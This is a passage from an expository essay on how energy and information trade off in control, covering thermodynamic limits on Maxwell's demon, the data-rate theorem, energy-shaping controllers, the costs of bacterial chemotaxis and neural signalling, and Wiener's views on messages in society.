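Even this minimum assumes ideal conditions. In simulations, the controller came close to it only when the free bowl moved about 10,000 times more readily than the particle. A slower bowl couldn't keep up with the changing forces, which wasted energy.

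Boyd and colleagues found that a demon also needs the right kind of memory, which they present as a thermodynamic version of Ashby's law of requisite variety. Their demon reads a tape of symbols and gains work by making the tape more random. If the tape alternates between 0 and 1, half the symbols are 0s and half are 1s, so a demon without memory can't tell the tape from a series of coin tosses and gains nothing. A demon that remembers the last symbol can predict the next one, and the theoretical limit on its gain is kT ln 2 per symbol. Boyd and colleagues found that a single demon with finite memory can't reach this limit.

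### Bits and joules in ordinary machines

Control alone cannot run a machine on the heat of a room, because the controller can gain at most kT ln 2 of energy per bit of information and must use at least that much to erase the bit. Any controller that keeps overwriting unknown old readings has the same minimum energy use per bit.

Electronics use far more energy than this minimum. In 2014 Jun and colleagues put the lowest switching energies in computers at about 1,000 kT, more than 1,400 times kT ln 2. Multiplying a machine's bits by kT ln 2 is therefore almost useless for estimating how much electricity it uses. They put the energy that living things use to sense their surroundings and make decisions at 10 to 100 kT. At that scale, the minimum could be a noticeable part of the energy used.

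This suggests a test Wiener didn't provide, which is to compare the energy a system handles per bit with kT. When the two are close, as in Szilard's box, energy and information have to be analyzed together. In a thermostat or a gun turret, the energy per bit is so much larger than kT that an engineer can safely treat energy and information separately.

At this exchange rate, information isn't a practical energy source for ordinary machines either. A demon at room temperature would have to gather and use about 3.4 × 10²¹ bits, or more than 400 million terabytes, to lift a one-kilogram bag of sugar by a metre using information alone. A crane can lift the same bag after a single command to start. In the Sagawa–Ueda formula, the crane's energy comes from −ΔF, the free energy that its fuel or battery gives up, and the information term is negligible.

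kT ln 2 also does not limit how much energy a bit can save someone who already has a power supply. If a correct reading keeps a 2,000-watt heater switched off for an hour in a room that is already warm, it saves 7.2 million joules, about 2.5 × 10²⁷ times kT ln 2. The saving depends on the heater's power and on how long it would otherwise have run.

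## Can an engineer design a controller without counting energy?

Some theorems in control theory limit what any controller can do based on how many bits it receives, without any reference to energy. But some control engineers design around stored energy, and think that ignoring it makes controllers worse.

### A bit of information for a bit of control

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measured control by how far it lowers the entropy of the controlled system, meaning the uncertainty about its state. Let X be the state before the controller acts, X′ the state afterwards, and C the action it takes. In open-loop control, C is independent of X. In closed-loop control, a sensor reading links the two, and the mutual information I(X; C) is the number of bits the controller has gathered. Their result is

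H(X) − H(X′) ≤ D + I(X; C),

where D is the largest reduction that any single action could achieve in open-loop control. Each bit gathered therefore lowers the system's entropy by at most one bit more than open-loop control could.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, later gave a short proof:

1. The reading reduces the average uncertainty about the state from H(X) to H(X|C). The difference is I(X; C).
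2. The controller then applies one action to all the states that are still possible, just as an open-loop controller would. The action removes at most D, so H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − D.
3. Someone who doesn't know which action the controller took is at least as uncertain about the result as someone who does, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C).

Combining these gives the limit. D must be the largest reduction over all possible starting uncertainties, because a reading can make an action more effective. For example, an action that merges two rare states removes little uncertainty on average, but it removes one bit if a reading has already shown that the system is in one of them, with equal probability for each.

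Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller can only leave it alone or flip it. Without a sensor, neither action reduces the uncertainty, so D is zero. With a perfect sensor, the controller can always turn the switch off, which removes 1 bit of uncertainty. If the sensor is right nine times in ten, the controller gathers 0.53 bits of information. It removes the same amount of uncertainty, because the switch still ends up on one time in ten.

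A controller can also waste information. Suppose a room's temperature varies around its set point with a standard deviation of 1 °C, the sensor's errors have the same spread, and both follow a bell curve. Each reading then carries half a bit of information about the temperature. A controller that corrects the whole measured error replaces the room's variation with the sensor's errors, so the spread is still 1 °C. If it corrects only half the measured error, the spread falls to 0.71 °C, a reduction of half a bit, which is the most the limit allows.

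Ashby's law of requisite variety is closely related to this limit. In his table of weather and heater settings, no temperature appears twice in a column, so D is zero and the limit becomes his formula for Shannon entropies. When a temperature can appear up to k times in a column, D is log₂ k. In these terms, a tortoise's shell is an open-loop action with a large D.

Touchette and Lloyd stress that their result depends on no thermodynamic or even physical principles. It applies equally to a switch and, when multiplied by kT ln 2, gives a limit on Maxwell's demon like the one Sagawa and Ueda derived. Still, D often depends on energy in practice. A marble in a bowl settles at the bottom without a sensor because friction dissipates its energy. When an engineer replaces information with an action that has a large D, some of the system's entropy has to go into the surroundings.

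Low entropy isn't enough for control either. If a room stays at exactly 5 °C, there is no uncertainty about its temperature, but the heating is still poor. Touchette and Lloyd treat the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite for control and accept that control requires more.

### The data-rate theorem

An unstable system makes its own errors grow. In a linear system, any deviation is a sum of patterns, called modes, each of which changes by a fixed factor λ at every time step. A mode with |λ| above 1 grows, and one with |λ| below 1 dies away. The data-rate theorem states that a controller can stabilise the system only if the channel from the sensor carries more than

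Σ log₂|λ| bits per step,

where the sum runs over the unstable modes. A system with modes of 3, 1.5 and 0.5 needs more than 1.58 + 0.58 = 2.17 bits per step (the terms are rounded), and the third mode needs none. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits the theorem to several groups, who proved it under different assumptions.

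To see why, suppose the system has one mode and the controller has narrowed the state down to an interval. A message chosen from M possibilities can at best narrow that interval to one of M equal parts. The controller's action moves the remaining part without shrinking it, and the system stretches it by a factor of λ. The interval therefore shrinks only if M is greater than λ, which means more than log₂ λ bits per step. In Touchette and Lloyd's formula, D is −log₂ λ because every available action leaves the state with log₂ λ more bits of uncertainty, and the first log₂ λ bits of information only offset that increase.

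Touchette and Lloyd tested their limit on the logistic map, a simple formula that produces chaotic sequences. At one setting, the map stretches small intervals by a factor of about 1.5 per step. Their limit implies that no controller can confine the sequence to an interval narrower than about 1.5 times the sensor's resolution. In their simulations, a standard method for controlling chaos kept the interval close to this minimum width but above it.

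In a physical example, a motor at a hinge keeps a uniform 1-metre rod balanced upright. Without correction, a small tilt grows by a factor of e about every 0.26 seconds, so the motor's controller needs at least 5.5 bits per second. A rod with twice the mass needs the same number of bits, but the motor has to push twice as hard.

*Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) points out that information-theoretic limits like the limit on data hold for any stabilising controller that doesn't use future readings, including one that learns. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) derives limits for systems whose parameters the engineer knows only roughly. These limits depend on the size of that uncertainty as well as on the system's instability.

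A channel that sends exactly one of M messages at each step sometimes needs more bits per step than the theorem's average. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, proved that a system with growth factor a and random disturbances needs M to be at least the whole-number part of a, plus one. For a = 1.5 that is two messages, or 1 bit per step, although an average of 0.58 bits would be enough if message lengths could vary.

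Their method for factors between 1 and 2 usually sends only the sign of the state, but occasionally it uses the bit to report whether the state is still within the expected bounds. If a large disturbance has pushed the state outside them, the controller stops acting and checks wider and wider bounds until it finds the state again.

The channel's reliability matters as well as its average capacity. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* examines noisy channels that can't deliver log₂ λ bits per step without error. Such a channel can go wrong for an arbitrarily long time while uncertainty about the state grows. The controller may keep the state stable on average, but very large deviations remain much more likely than under a bell curve.

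### When information is not enough

None of these theorems limits how strongly the controller can act. A system with one number for its state shows why that matters:

x → 2x + u, with |u| ≤ 1.

At each step the deviation x doubles, and the actuator can add or subtract at most 1. The controller must bring x to zero.

Suppose the controller has perfect information about x. If x starts at 0.8, subtracting 1 gives 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and subtracting 1 again gives 0.2. On the third step, subtracting 0.4 brings x to zero. If x starts at 1.2, subtracting the maximum of 1 each time gives 1.4, then 1.8, then 2.6, so x keeps growing even with perfect information.

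The boundary is at 1. The strongest correction takes x to 2x − 1, which is twice as far from 1 as x was. A state below 1 therefore moves towards zero, a state above 1 moves away, and a state at exactly 1 stays there. In general, an actuator of strength U can bring back only deviations smaller than U/(λ − 1).

If the controller starts out knowing only that x is between −0.8 and 0.8, it can learn the sign of x with 1 bit per step. If x is positive, the best correction is −0.8, which puts the next state between −0.8 and 0.8 again. The bit removes exactly as much uncertainty as the doubling adds. With three possible messages per step, or 1.58 bits, the interval shrinks. The table shows the largest possible deviation after each step under the best strategy.

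| Information per step | Actuator limit | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| 1 bit | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Three messages | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Perfect | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Perfect | 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Perfect | 2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 bit | 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

A stronger actuator brings the state at 1.2 back under control if the information is good enough, but it doesn't help a controller that receives only 1 bit per step. On the first step from 0.8, perfect information is no better than three messages, because the actuator is already at its limit. Neither information nor actuator strength can replace the other. Even the 1-bit controller that keeps the interval from widening here would fail under small random disturbances, because each would widen the interval a little further.

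The method of Kostina and colleagues handles large disturbances only because it doesn't limit the size of the corrections. After a large disturbance, the controller has to make a correction of similar size. A real actuator can make only limited corrections, so one sufficiently large disturbance would carry an unstable state too far for the actuator to bring it back.

A controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it can recover. *Local stabilization of an unstable parabolic equation via saturated controls* (2019) estimates this region for unstable systems described by the kind of equation used for the spread of heat. It also notes that when the region has an edge, recovery can't follow a single exponential rate throughout it. The same is true of the example above, where the state reaches zero in three steps from 0.8 but takes ten from 0.999.

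An engineer can use the limit |u| ≤ 1 in the calculation without counting joules, because the limit is not a quantity of energy. It might be a motor's maximum torque, which a bigger battery wouldn't raise. But someone has to work out the limit's value from the motor and its power supply.

Allahverdyan and Saakian combined the two requirements in one formula. Their controller slowly adjusts one parameter of a physical system, such as the stiffness of a spring, up to some maximum rate. The fastest possible fall in the system's entropy is proportional to that maximum rate. The fall is slower when the controller has less information about the system's state, and it is zero when the controller has none, however strong the controller is. So a stronger actuator can partly make up for poor information, as long as there is some.

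In one example, the controller can tell only whether an oscillating body is beyond a certain point. The entropy falls until the swings become too small to reach that point, because the reading then stops changing.

### Shaping stored energy

In *Putting Energy Back in Control*, Ortega, van der Schaft and colleagues (2001) criticise the habit of treating a controller and the system it controls as signal processors. They argue that for nonlinear systems this makes it hard to use what the engineer already knows about the physics. The engineer then has to amplify the error heavily to be safe, which amplifies noise, wears out actuators and uses a lot of energy. In *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, Nair, Evans and colleagues asked how few bits per second could stabilise a given system. Iven Mareels co-wrote both papers, so the two approaches are evidently compatible enough for one person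 to use both.

The energy approach starts from passivity. Take a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, with friction b. If q is the distance from the rest position, v the speed and F an outside force, the stored energy is

H = ½kq² + ½mv²,

and from Newton's law it changes at the rate

dH/dt = Fv − bv².

The first term is the power that the outside force supplies, and the second is the power lost to friction. A system is passive if its stored energy never rises by more than the energy supplied from outside, and H is then called its storage function. If the spring has a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, stretching it by 10 cm stores 0.5 joules, and nobody can extract more than that without first putting more in.

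Passivity guarantees a kind of stability. Once released, the mass cannot move more than 10 cm from its rest position, because that would take more than 0.5 joules. Two passive systems joined by a link that creates no energy form another passive system, whose storage function is the sum of theirs. An engineer can therefore build a large system from passive parts without analysing every combination of their signals.

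Now suppose the mass should come to rest at a new position q*. A motor can apply the force

F = kq − K(q − q*) − cv.

The first term cancels the force of the real spring, and the second acts like a spring of stiffness K centred on q*. The mass then behaves as if its stored energy were ½K(q − q*)² + ½mv², which is lowest when the mass is at rest at q*. Engineers call this energy shaping. The last term, called damping injection, adds friction of strength c. The new energy function then falls at the rate (b + c)v² until the mass stops. Ortega and colleagues point out that a similar method, with a term that compensates for gravity, was already well established for robot arms.

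Such a controller also tolerates some errors in the engineer's model. Any friction the engineer has overlooked only takes more energy out and can't make the mass unstable. But adding damping doesn't always improve performance, as Ortega and colleagues acknowledge.

Energy shaping still requires information. The spring of stiffness K exists only in the controller's calculations, which depend on measurements of position and speed. If the speed reading has the wrong sign, the damping term pushes the mass in the direction it is already moving.

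Recent research on information engines started from the goal of extracting work and arrived at the same rule. In 2026, Whitelam and colleagues trained a neural network to extract work from a vibrating beam using the beam's velocity, and the network in effect learned damping injection. Better velocity readings let it extract more work, but only up to a limit set by the flow of heat into the beam.

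### Running down the battery

Holding the stretched spring at 10 cm takes a force of 10 newtons, but the mass isn't moving, so the force supplies no mechanical power. A real electric motor would still heat up, because it needs a current to produce the force. The simplest energy-shaping controllers rely on the mechanical power being zero at the new position, so they need only a finite amount of energy to bring the system there and keep it there.

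Ortega and colleagues use two circuits to show where this stops working. In the first, a capacitor and a resistor are in series, and no current flows once the capacitor has charged. In the second, the resistor is connected across the capacitor, so keeping the capacitor charged means supplying the resistor with current indefinitely. At 10 volts and 100 ohms, that takes 1 watt, or 86,400 joules a day, so a controller with a finite store of energy would eventually run out.

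A heated room is like the second circuit because it loses heat through its walls as long as it is warmer than the air outside. The 2,000-watt heater can hold the room at 20 °C only because the mains keeps supplying it with energy.

They solve this by modelling the controller as an unlimited source of energy, with a link to the system whose strength depends on the system's state. A powered gun turret works in a similar way, with an error signal controlling the current from a generator. In this model, the total energy supplied no longer constrains the design. The energy function still shapes the system's behaviour, but someone else has to make sure that the supply is large enough. Garcia Canseco, Jeltsema and colleagues, in *Power-based control of physical systems*, avoided the same obstacle by shaping a function related to power instead of energy.

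### Willems's door-closer

The mathematician Jan Willems objected to the signal picture on more general grounds. His example, in *On Interconnections, Control, and Feedback* (Willems, 1997), is an automatic door closer, which has a spring that pulls the door shut and a damper that stops it from slamming. The designer chooses a spring strong enough to close the door but not so strong that people struggle to open it, then adjusts the damping so that the door closes quickly and gently.

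The door closer is a controller, but it has no separate sensor or signal. An engineer could still describe it as a feedback controller whose input is the door's angle and whose output is a force. The force has three parts, which depend on the door's angle, velocity and acceleration, and the third comes from the closer's own mass. A textbook would warn against such a controller, because calculating velocity and acceleration from a noisy measurement of the angle amplifies the noise. The closer avoids this problem because it doesn't measure the angle.

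In Willems's view, the door and the closer share an angle and exert equal and opposite forces, but neither sends anything to the other. He proposes describing each physical system by the set of motions that its laws allow. Connecting two systems leaves only the motions that both sets of laws allow. Designing a controller then means choosing a second system that rules out the unwanted motions.

Willems's door closer fits Touchette and Lloyd's formula. It brings the door to the same closed position from any angle, so it reduces uncertainty without a sensor. This reduction belongs in D, and the damper achieves it by dissipating the energy that people put into the spring when they opened the door. Willems shows that some controllers have no signal path, but he doesn't show that a controller can do without information when every available action increases the uncertainty. He also calls the signal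 view extremely useful for many control problems and objects only to treating it as universal.

### Loading, buffers and amplifiers

The shared variables that Willems describes cause a practical problem for sensors. Engineers call it loading. A sensor has to interact with the thing it measures, and the interaction can change the reading. Suppose someone puts a thermometer at 20 °C into 10 grams of water at 60 °C, and the thermometer takes as much heat to warm as 2 grams of water. They settle at 53.3 °C. The thermometer shows the water's current temperature correctly, but the aim was to measure the original 60 °C. A thermometer one-twentieth the size would settle at 59.6 °C.

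The same thing happens between a sensor and the circuit that reads it. Suppose a sensor produces 1 volt through an internal resistance of 10,000 ohms. If the circuit reading it also has a resistance of 10,000 ohms, the voltage between them falls to 0.5 volts, and the controller acts on half the true reading. The stiff valve loaded Watt's governor in the same way when it pulled the balls away from their proper height.

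An electronic buffer solves the problem in the circuit. It is an amplifier that reproduces the input voltage at its output while drawing very little current from the sensor. A buffer with an input resistance of 10 million ohms receives 0.999 volts, and the sensor supplies a ten-millionth of a watt. The current for the next circuit comes from the buffer's own power supply. But a buffer can't undo the thermometer's effect on the water, which happens before there is any voltage to copy. To reduce that effect, the engineer needs a smaller thermometer or more water.

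Willems recognises amplifiers of this kind as an exception to his argument. In many physical devices, either of two linked variables can drive the other. Applying a voltage to a resistor produces a current, and forcing a current through it produces a voltage. But applying a voltage to the output of an operational amplifier, a common component for building buffers, doesn't produce the corresponding voltage at its input. The signal passes only from input to output, as engineers assume when they draw arrows in a block diagram.

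Engineers build the separation of signal from power into a gun turret by placing a buffer after the sensor and a powered amplifier before the motor. They have to count energy when they choose these parts, because the supply must cover the steady losses and the motor must be strong enough for the largest expected disturbance. They can then usually write the control rule in terms of signals alone, but the rule is valid only while the amplifier has power in reserve.

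## What does control cost a cell or a brain?

An animal or a bacterium runs its sensors, signals and movements on one limited supply of food. When Wiener argued that energy is not the main thing to count in a nerve cell, he assumed that the cell has plenty of power, as a vacuum tube does. That assumption needs checking against how much energy cells use.

### How a bacterium steers

*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long, swims in short, straight runs. Between runs it tumbles, which turns it in a random new direction. It can't choose that direction, so it steers only by delaying the next tumble while conditions are improving. Runs towards food therefore last longer on average than runs away from it.

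The feedback loop starts at clusters of receptors in the cell's membrane, which bind an attractant such as the amino acid aspartate. When more attractant binds, CheA, an enzyme attached to the receptors, becomes less active. CheA activates a small protein, CheY, which diffuses to the motors that drive the cell's tails and makes a tumble more likely. So when attractant rises, CheA activates less CheY, and the cell tumbles less often and runs for longer. The run carries the receptors into a new concentration of attractant, which closes the loop.

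Adaptation lets the cell respond to whether the amount of attractant is rising, rather than only to the amount itself. After a rise has lowered CheA's activity, another enzyme slowly attaches methyl groups (small chemical tags) to the receptors until the activity returns to its usual level. The tags then reflect the recent concentration, so CheA's activity depends on how far the present concentration differs from it. *Thermodynamic Costs of Information Processing in Sensory Adaptation* describes such systems as combining a fast activity with a slow memory. In *E. coli*, the activity responds within a fraction of a second and adapts over about ten seconds.

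According to *Chemotactic response and adaptation dynamics in Escherichia coli* (Clausznitzer, Oleksiuk and colleagues, 2010), adaptation also lets the cell detect attractants over a wide range of background concentrations, but it is significantly imprecise after large increases in concentration.

### The energy used in adapting

Adaptation is a feedback loop inside the larger one, with a set point for CheA's activity. At thermal equilibrium, the activity would settle at a different level for each concentration. To hold it at one level, one enzyme has to keep adding tags while another removes them, which uses energy even when nothing outside the cell changes.

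Lan, Sartori and colleagues worked out how much energy this takes in *The energy-speed-accuracy trade-off in sensory adaptation* (2012). *Broken detailed balance and non-equilibrium dynamics in living systems* (2017), a review, describes how they derived a relation between energy use, speed and accuracy. It has roughly the form

P = C × r × ln(ε₀/ε),

where P is the power, r is the speed of adaptation, and ε is the error that remains once the activity has settled. C and ε₀ depend on the cell's chemistry. If ε₀ is 1, cutting the error from 10 per cent to 1 per cent doubles the power, and so does adapting twice as fast. A further cut to 0.1 per cent adds only the same amount again, so accuracy is fairly cheap.

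Lan and colleagues also tested cells in a medium without nutrients. As the cells lost energy, they adapted more slowly but just as accurately. A cell that adapts more slowly compares the present with an older memory. Ashby's method of taking energy for granted doesn't work well here, because a shrinking supply changes the controller.

The relation describes the speed of adaptation by a single time constant, so it can't show how efficient adaptation is at each moment. *Stochastic thermodynamic limit on E. coli adaptation by Information geometric approach* (2018) tracked this efficiency in simulations and found that a certain level of noise made adaptation efficient.

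### Steering on a hundredth of a bit

In *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited* (2021), Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues measured how much information reaches CheA. They tracked swimming cells to learn what changes in concentration a cell meets. In cells stuck to glass, they recorded how CheA's activity responded to 10 per cent steps in attractant concentration, and how much it fluctuated at constant concentration. From these measurements they calculated the rate at which CheA's activity gains information about changes in concentration.

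They also derived the highest speed at which a cell that swims this way could drift up a gradient at a given information rate. This limit rises with the square root of the rate, so doubling it takes four times as many bits per second. The table, calculated from their fitted results, covers gradients in which the concentration rises by a factor of e (about 2.7) over the distance shown. During runs the cells swim at about 23 micrometres per second.

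| Distance for an e-fold rise | Information (bits per second) | Highest possible drift (µm per second) | Measured drift (µm per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 0.002 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| 5 mm | 0.009 | 1.3 | 0.86 |
| 2.5 mm | 0.035 | 2.6 | 1.7 |

The cells reach about 66 per cent of the limit even though they get so few bits. A cell would need about 1 bit per second to find out before every tumble whether the concentration is rising or falling. A yes-or-no sensor that gives a hundredth of a bit per reading is right only 56 per cent of the time. A bias that small still moves the cell up the gradient because it adds up over many runs.

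A much better sensor is physically possible. *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024), by the same group, compared the cells with an ideal cell that used the arrival of every attractant molecule at its receptors. In shallow gradients, real cells obtained at most about a hundredth of the ideal cell's information. Most of the loss came from random fluctuations in the cells' own signalling, not from the irregular arrival of molecules. By the square-root rule, a hundred times as much information would allow up to ten times the drift speed, if the gradient was shallow enough for the rule to apply.

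Energy may be part of the reason the cells do no better. *Theory for the optimal detection of time-varying signals in cellular sensing systems* points out that a cell needs both proteins and energy to store its receptors' history, which it must do to average out noise. A noisy sensor might therefore be a sensible way to save both, but Mattingly and colleagues leave open which constraint is responsible.

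### Sending a bit across a cell

CheY has to carry its information about a micrometre from the receptors to the motors. Bryant and Machta (2022), in *Physical constraints in intracellular signaling*, calculated the least energy that such a link needs. They accept that moving information has no fundamental energy cost, and ask what it takes in a watery cell, at a useful speed, with parts the size of proteins. For a messenger that diffuses in three dimensions, the minimum energy per bit is

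E = 0.88 × kT × d²/(s₁s₂),

where d is the distance, s₁ the size of the sender and s₂ the size of the receiver.

| Link | Distance | Size of sender and receiver | Minimum energy per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusing messenger | 1 µm | 10 nm | 8,800 kT |
| Diffusing messenger | 1 µm | 5 nm | 35,000 kT |
| Diffusing messenger | 10 µm | 10 nm | 880,000 kT |
| Electrical signal along a membrane | 1 µm | 10 nm | 22,000 kT |

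Messenger molecules spread out in all directions, so at twice the distance the change in concentration is half as large, while the random background is the same. To compensate, the sender has to double its signal, and the energy rises with the square of the signal. A small sender needs more energy because it has to crowd its messengers into a small space. A small receiver gets a noisier reading because it detects fewer molecules.

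The formula holds only for slow signals. Diffusion blurs a signal that changes quickly, and beyond a certain distance the energy per bit rises exponentially. For a typical messenger, that distance is about 9 micrometres at one cycle every ten seconds, and less than a tenth of a micrometre at 1,000 cycles per second. Electrical signals use more energy at short range, but at 1,000 cycles per second they can travel more than a centimetre along Bryant and Machta's idealised flat membrane. Information in a neuron may have to travel a millimetre in a few milliseconds, which is too fast for diffusion.

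These minimums are thousands of times larger than kT ln 2, but the total for a bacterium can be tiny. Sending a hundredth of a bit per second over 1 micrometre takes at least 88 kT per second. Splitting one molecule of ATP, which powers most of a cell's work, releases around 20 kT. Four or five molecules a second would therefore be enough, and a growing bacterium uses millions. Its real messenger system probably uses far more than this minimum, since enzymes keep switching CheY on and off whether or not the concentration changes.

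### Nerve cells on a budget

Neurons handle much more information. A resting neuron is like a charged battery, because pumps in its membrane use ATP to keep sodium ions outside. A signal opens channels, and the energy stored by the pumps (Bateson's "collateral energy") drives the ions in. The pumps then use more ATP to move them out again.

Sending one bit across a single chemical synapse in a blowfly's retina takes more than 100,000 ATP molecules (Laughlin, de Ruyter van Steveninck and Anderson 1998, cited in Schreiber, Machens and colleagues 2002). Another published figure for the synapse is about 10,000. Electrical signals within a photoreceptor or an interneuron take between one million and ten million ATP molecules per bit. Together, these figures range from about 200,000 kT to 200 million kT per bit.

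In *Fly photoreceptors demonstrate energy-information trade-offs in neural coding* (2007), Niven, Anderson and Laughlin compared light-sensitive cells from four species of fly. To stay ready in the dark, a cell uses energy at about 20 per cent of its maximum rate. In bright light the same cell sends more bits, so this energy is spread over more of them and each bit takes less. Across species, cells that can send more bits per second use more energy per bit. The highest rate is about 1,000 bits per second. An eye with more capacity than the fly needs uses extra energy even when the spare capacity is idle.

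The human brain has about 2 per cent of the body's mass and uses about 20 per cent of its energy, or roughly 20 watts. In the human cortex, a single spike (the brief electrical pulse that a neuron sends) uses around 2.4 billion ATP molecules, including its effects at thousands of synapses. If all the brain's 86 billion neurons used this much energy per spike, and the brain used all its energy for spikes, each neuron could fire only about once per second.

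A brain's energy supply limits how many signals its neurons can send, so Wiener's comparison with a vacuum tube is misleading about the supply. Comparing the energy per bit with kT isn't enough to show this limit. Both a neuron and a thermostat use far more than kT per bit, but energy and information can be treated separately in the thermostat because it draws its power from the mains.

His account of what a neuron does was better supported. Two neurons can each fire ten spikes a second and use the same energy, yet send quite different messages because their spikes are timed differently. The ATP that spikes use helps explain why they are rare, but not why a particular spike made a finger move.

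*Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* cites a finding that communication between neurons uses 35 times as much energy as computation in the human cortex. It argues that this favours a few neurons firing vigorously over many firing slowly. The fly cells make that less certain, because the high-performance ones used more energy per bit. According to *Beyond scaling*, the energy burden of communication gets worse as brains grow, because the wiring that links distant parts of the cortex grows faster than the cortex's computing does.

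### Ten bits per second

Despite all this signalling, people act on only about 10 bits of information per second, according to an estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024). An advanced typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

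They get similar figures for tasks that need hardly any movement. A competitor who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first has to memorise it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and one record holder inspected it for 5.5 seconds, so he took in about 12 bits per second. Other activities in their survey range from about 5 bits per second for simple choices in a laboratory to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. The figure of 10 bits per second is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate. *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, which Angle wrote for a company that makes brain implants, summarises the same evidence as less than 50 bits per second.

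The estimate depends on what counts as a difference. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder doesn't. Blinks and twitches don't count either.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", but thought that unconscious processes such as walking could involve much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). The data-rate theorem supports him. It implies that a person 1.8 metres tall, treated as a uniform rod hinged at the ankles, needs at least 4 bits per second just to avoid falling forwards or backwards. A typist at a standing desk must handle this information too, but none of it appears in the typed text.

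Zheng and Meister do discuss unconscious processing, but mainly as a way to store information. They describe kittens that grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, whose brains partly reorganised to match. Learning that edges lie within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180 provides only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits, of information. That is a reasonable answer about learning, but balance needs fresh information every moment, even if the brain stores none of it. Zheng and Meister also distinguish an "outer" brain, which handles fast sensory and motor signals, from an "inner" brain, which chooses what to do. This distinction is compatible with Sauerbrei's point, because the 10 bits per second describe the inner brain.

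They contrast this rate with the roughly 10⁹ bits per second that the senses take in, and call the ratio of 100 million perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science. Some of the gap arises because the larger rate is what the receptors can transmit, while the smaller includes only distinctions that matter to a task. A wildlife camera that records a billion bits per second and reports only "fox" or "no fox" would show an even larger gap. But this difference in measurement doesn't explain why people can pursue only one train of thought at a time, which Zheng and Meister treat as the harder part of the puzzle.

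A person who sends information slowly can still control a powerful machine. Zheng and Meister suggest that a paralysed person could direct a robotic exoskeleton with a few spoken commands, as long as the robot computed the movements itself. Its battery would supply the energy, and its sensors and software would supply most of the information.

### Twenty watts divided by ten bits

Dividing the brain's 20 watts by 10 bits per second gives 2 joules per bit, nearly 10²¹ times kT ln 2 at body temperature. The result depends almost entirely on which bits are counted.

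| What the bits measure | Bits per second | 20 watts divided by the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Choices in behaviour | 10 | 2 joules |
| Input from the senses | 10⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ joules |
| The most that 20 watts could rewrite at kT ln 2 each | 6.7 × 10²¹ | 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules |

The last rate is a theoretical upper limit from *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026), not an estimate of the brain's actual rate.

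The 2 joules per bit are the brain's total power divided by the typing rate, so they don't measure the energy needed to type a bit. When a typist slows from 10 bits per second to 5, the quotient doubles to 4 joules, and when she stops it becomes infinite, because her brain still uses roughly 20 watts. She would need most of that power anyway for seeing, breathing, staying upright and keeping neurons ready to fire. An extra 2 watts wouldn't let her type one more bit per second. The figure also doesn't show that the brain is wasteful, because nobody knows the least energy a brain would need to do the same things.

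### Friston's free energy

The "free energy" in the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle is a statistical quantity, measured in nats rather than joules, though it has the same mathematical form as the free energy of physics. Friston holds that living things act as if they had a model of what causes their sensations and kept the quantity F = Σ q(s) ln[q(s)/p(s, o)] as low as possible. Here o is what the senses register, q(s) is the probability that the brain currently gives to each possible cause s, and p(s, o) is the probability that its model gives to that cause and those sensations together. F is high when the model gives the sensations a low probability, or when q fits them badly. Proponents argue that this quantity is linked to physical energy, because a brain with a simple, accurate model has to revise its beliefs less, and by Landauer's principle smaller revisions can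 release less heat. The link is weak in practice, because neurons use at least hundreds of thousands of times more energy per bit than Landauer's minimum. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* objects to the broader idea that brains calculate with probabilities, arguing that doing so in full would take more energy than the brain has. This is a strong objection to the idea that the brain works out every probability explicitly, but a weaker one to Friston's claim that living things behave as if they did.

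## Do societies run on energy, on information, or on both?

A country, like an animal, needs a supply of energy and a way to coordinate its parts. Some social scientists have based their theories on coordination and others on energy. Chile's government had to manage both at once in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike. It had a new telex network for sending messages, but very few trucks were running.

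### Wiener's thesis and his doubts

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener argues that society "can only be understood through a study of the messages" and its means of communication. An order is a message, and whoever gives it needs a message back to know that the recipient has understood and obeyed. The indicators in the Panama Canal's control room give the lock master this confirmation, and Wiener says that states and armies need it too.

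His military example is the British defeat at Saratoga in 1777. General Burgoyne marched south from Canada, expecting to meet a second British army coming north from New York. In Wiener's account, officials in England drew up orders for this meeting but carelessly failed to send them, and two-way communication would have prevented the disaster. But General Howe, who commanded in New York, knew that Burgoyne was on his way. He took his army to Philadelphia instead and wrote to tell Burgoyne so. A firm order from London might have stopped Howe. Burgoyne's men were also outnumbered and short of food when they surrendered, and more messages would not have supplied the food.

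Wiener also writes that people get energy from food, but that it is "even more important" that they take in information and act on it. This ranking is hard to interpret, since people need information to find food and energy to act on that information.

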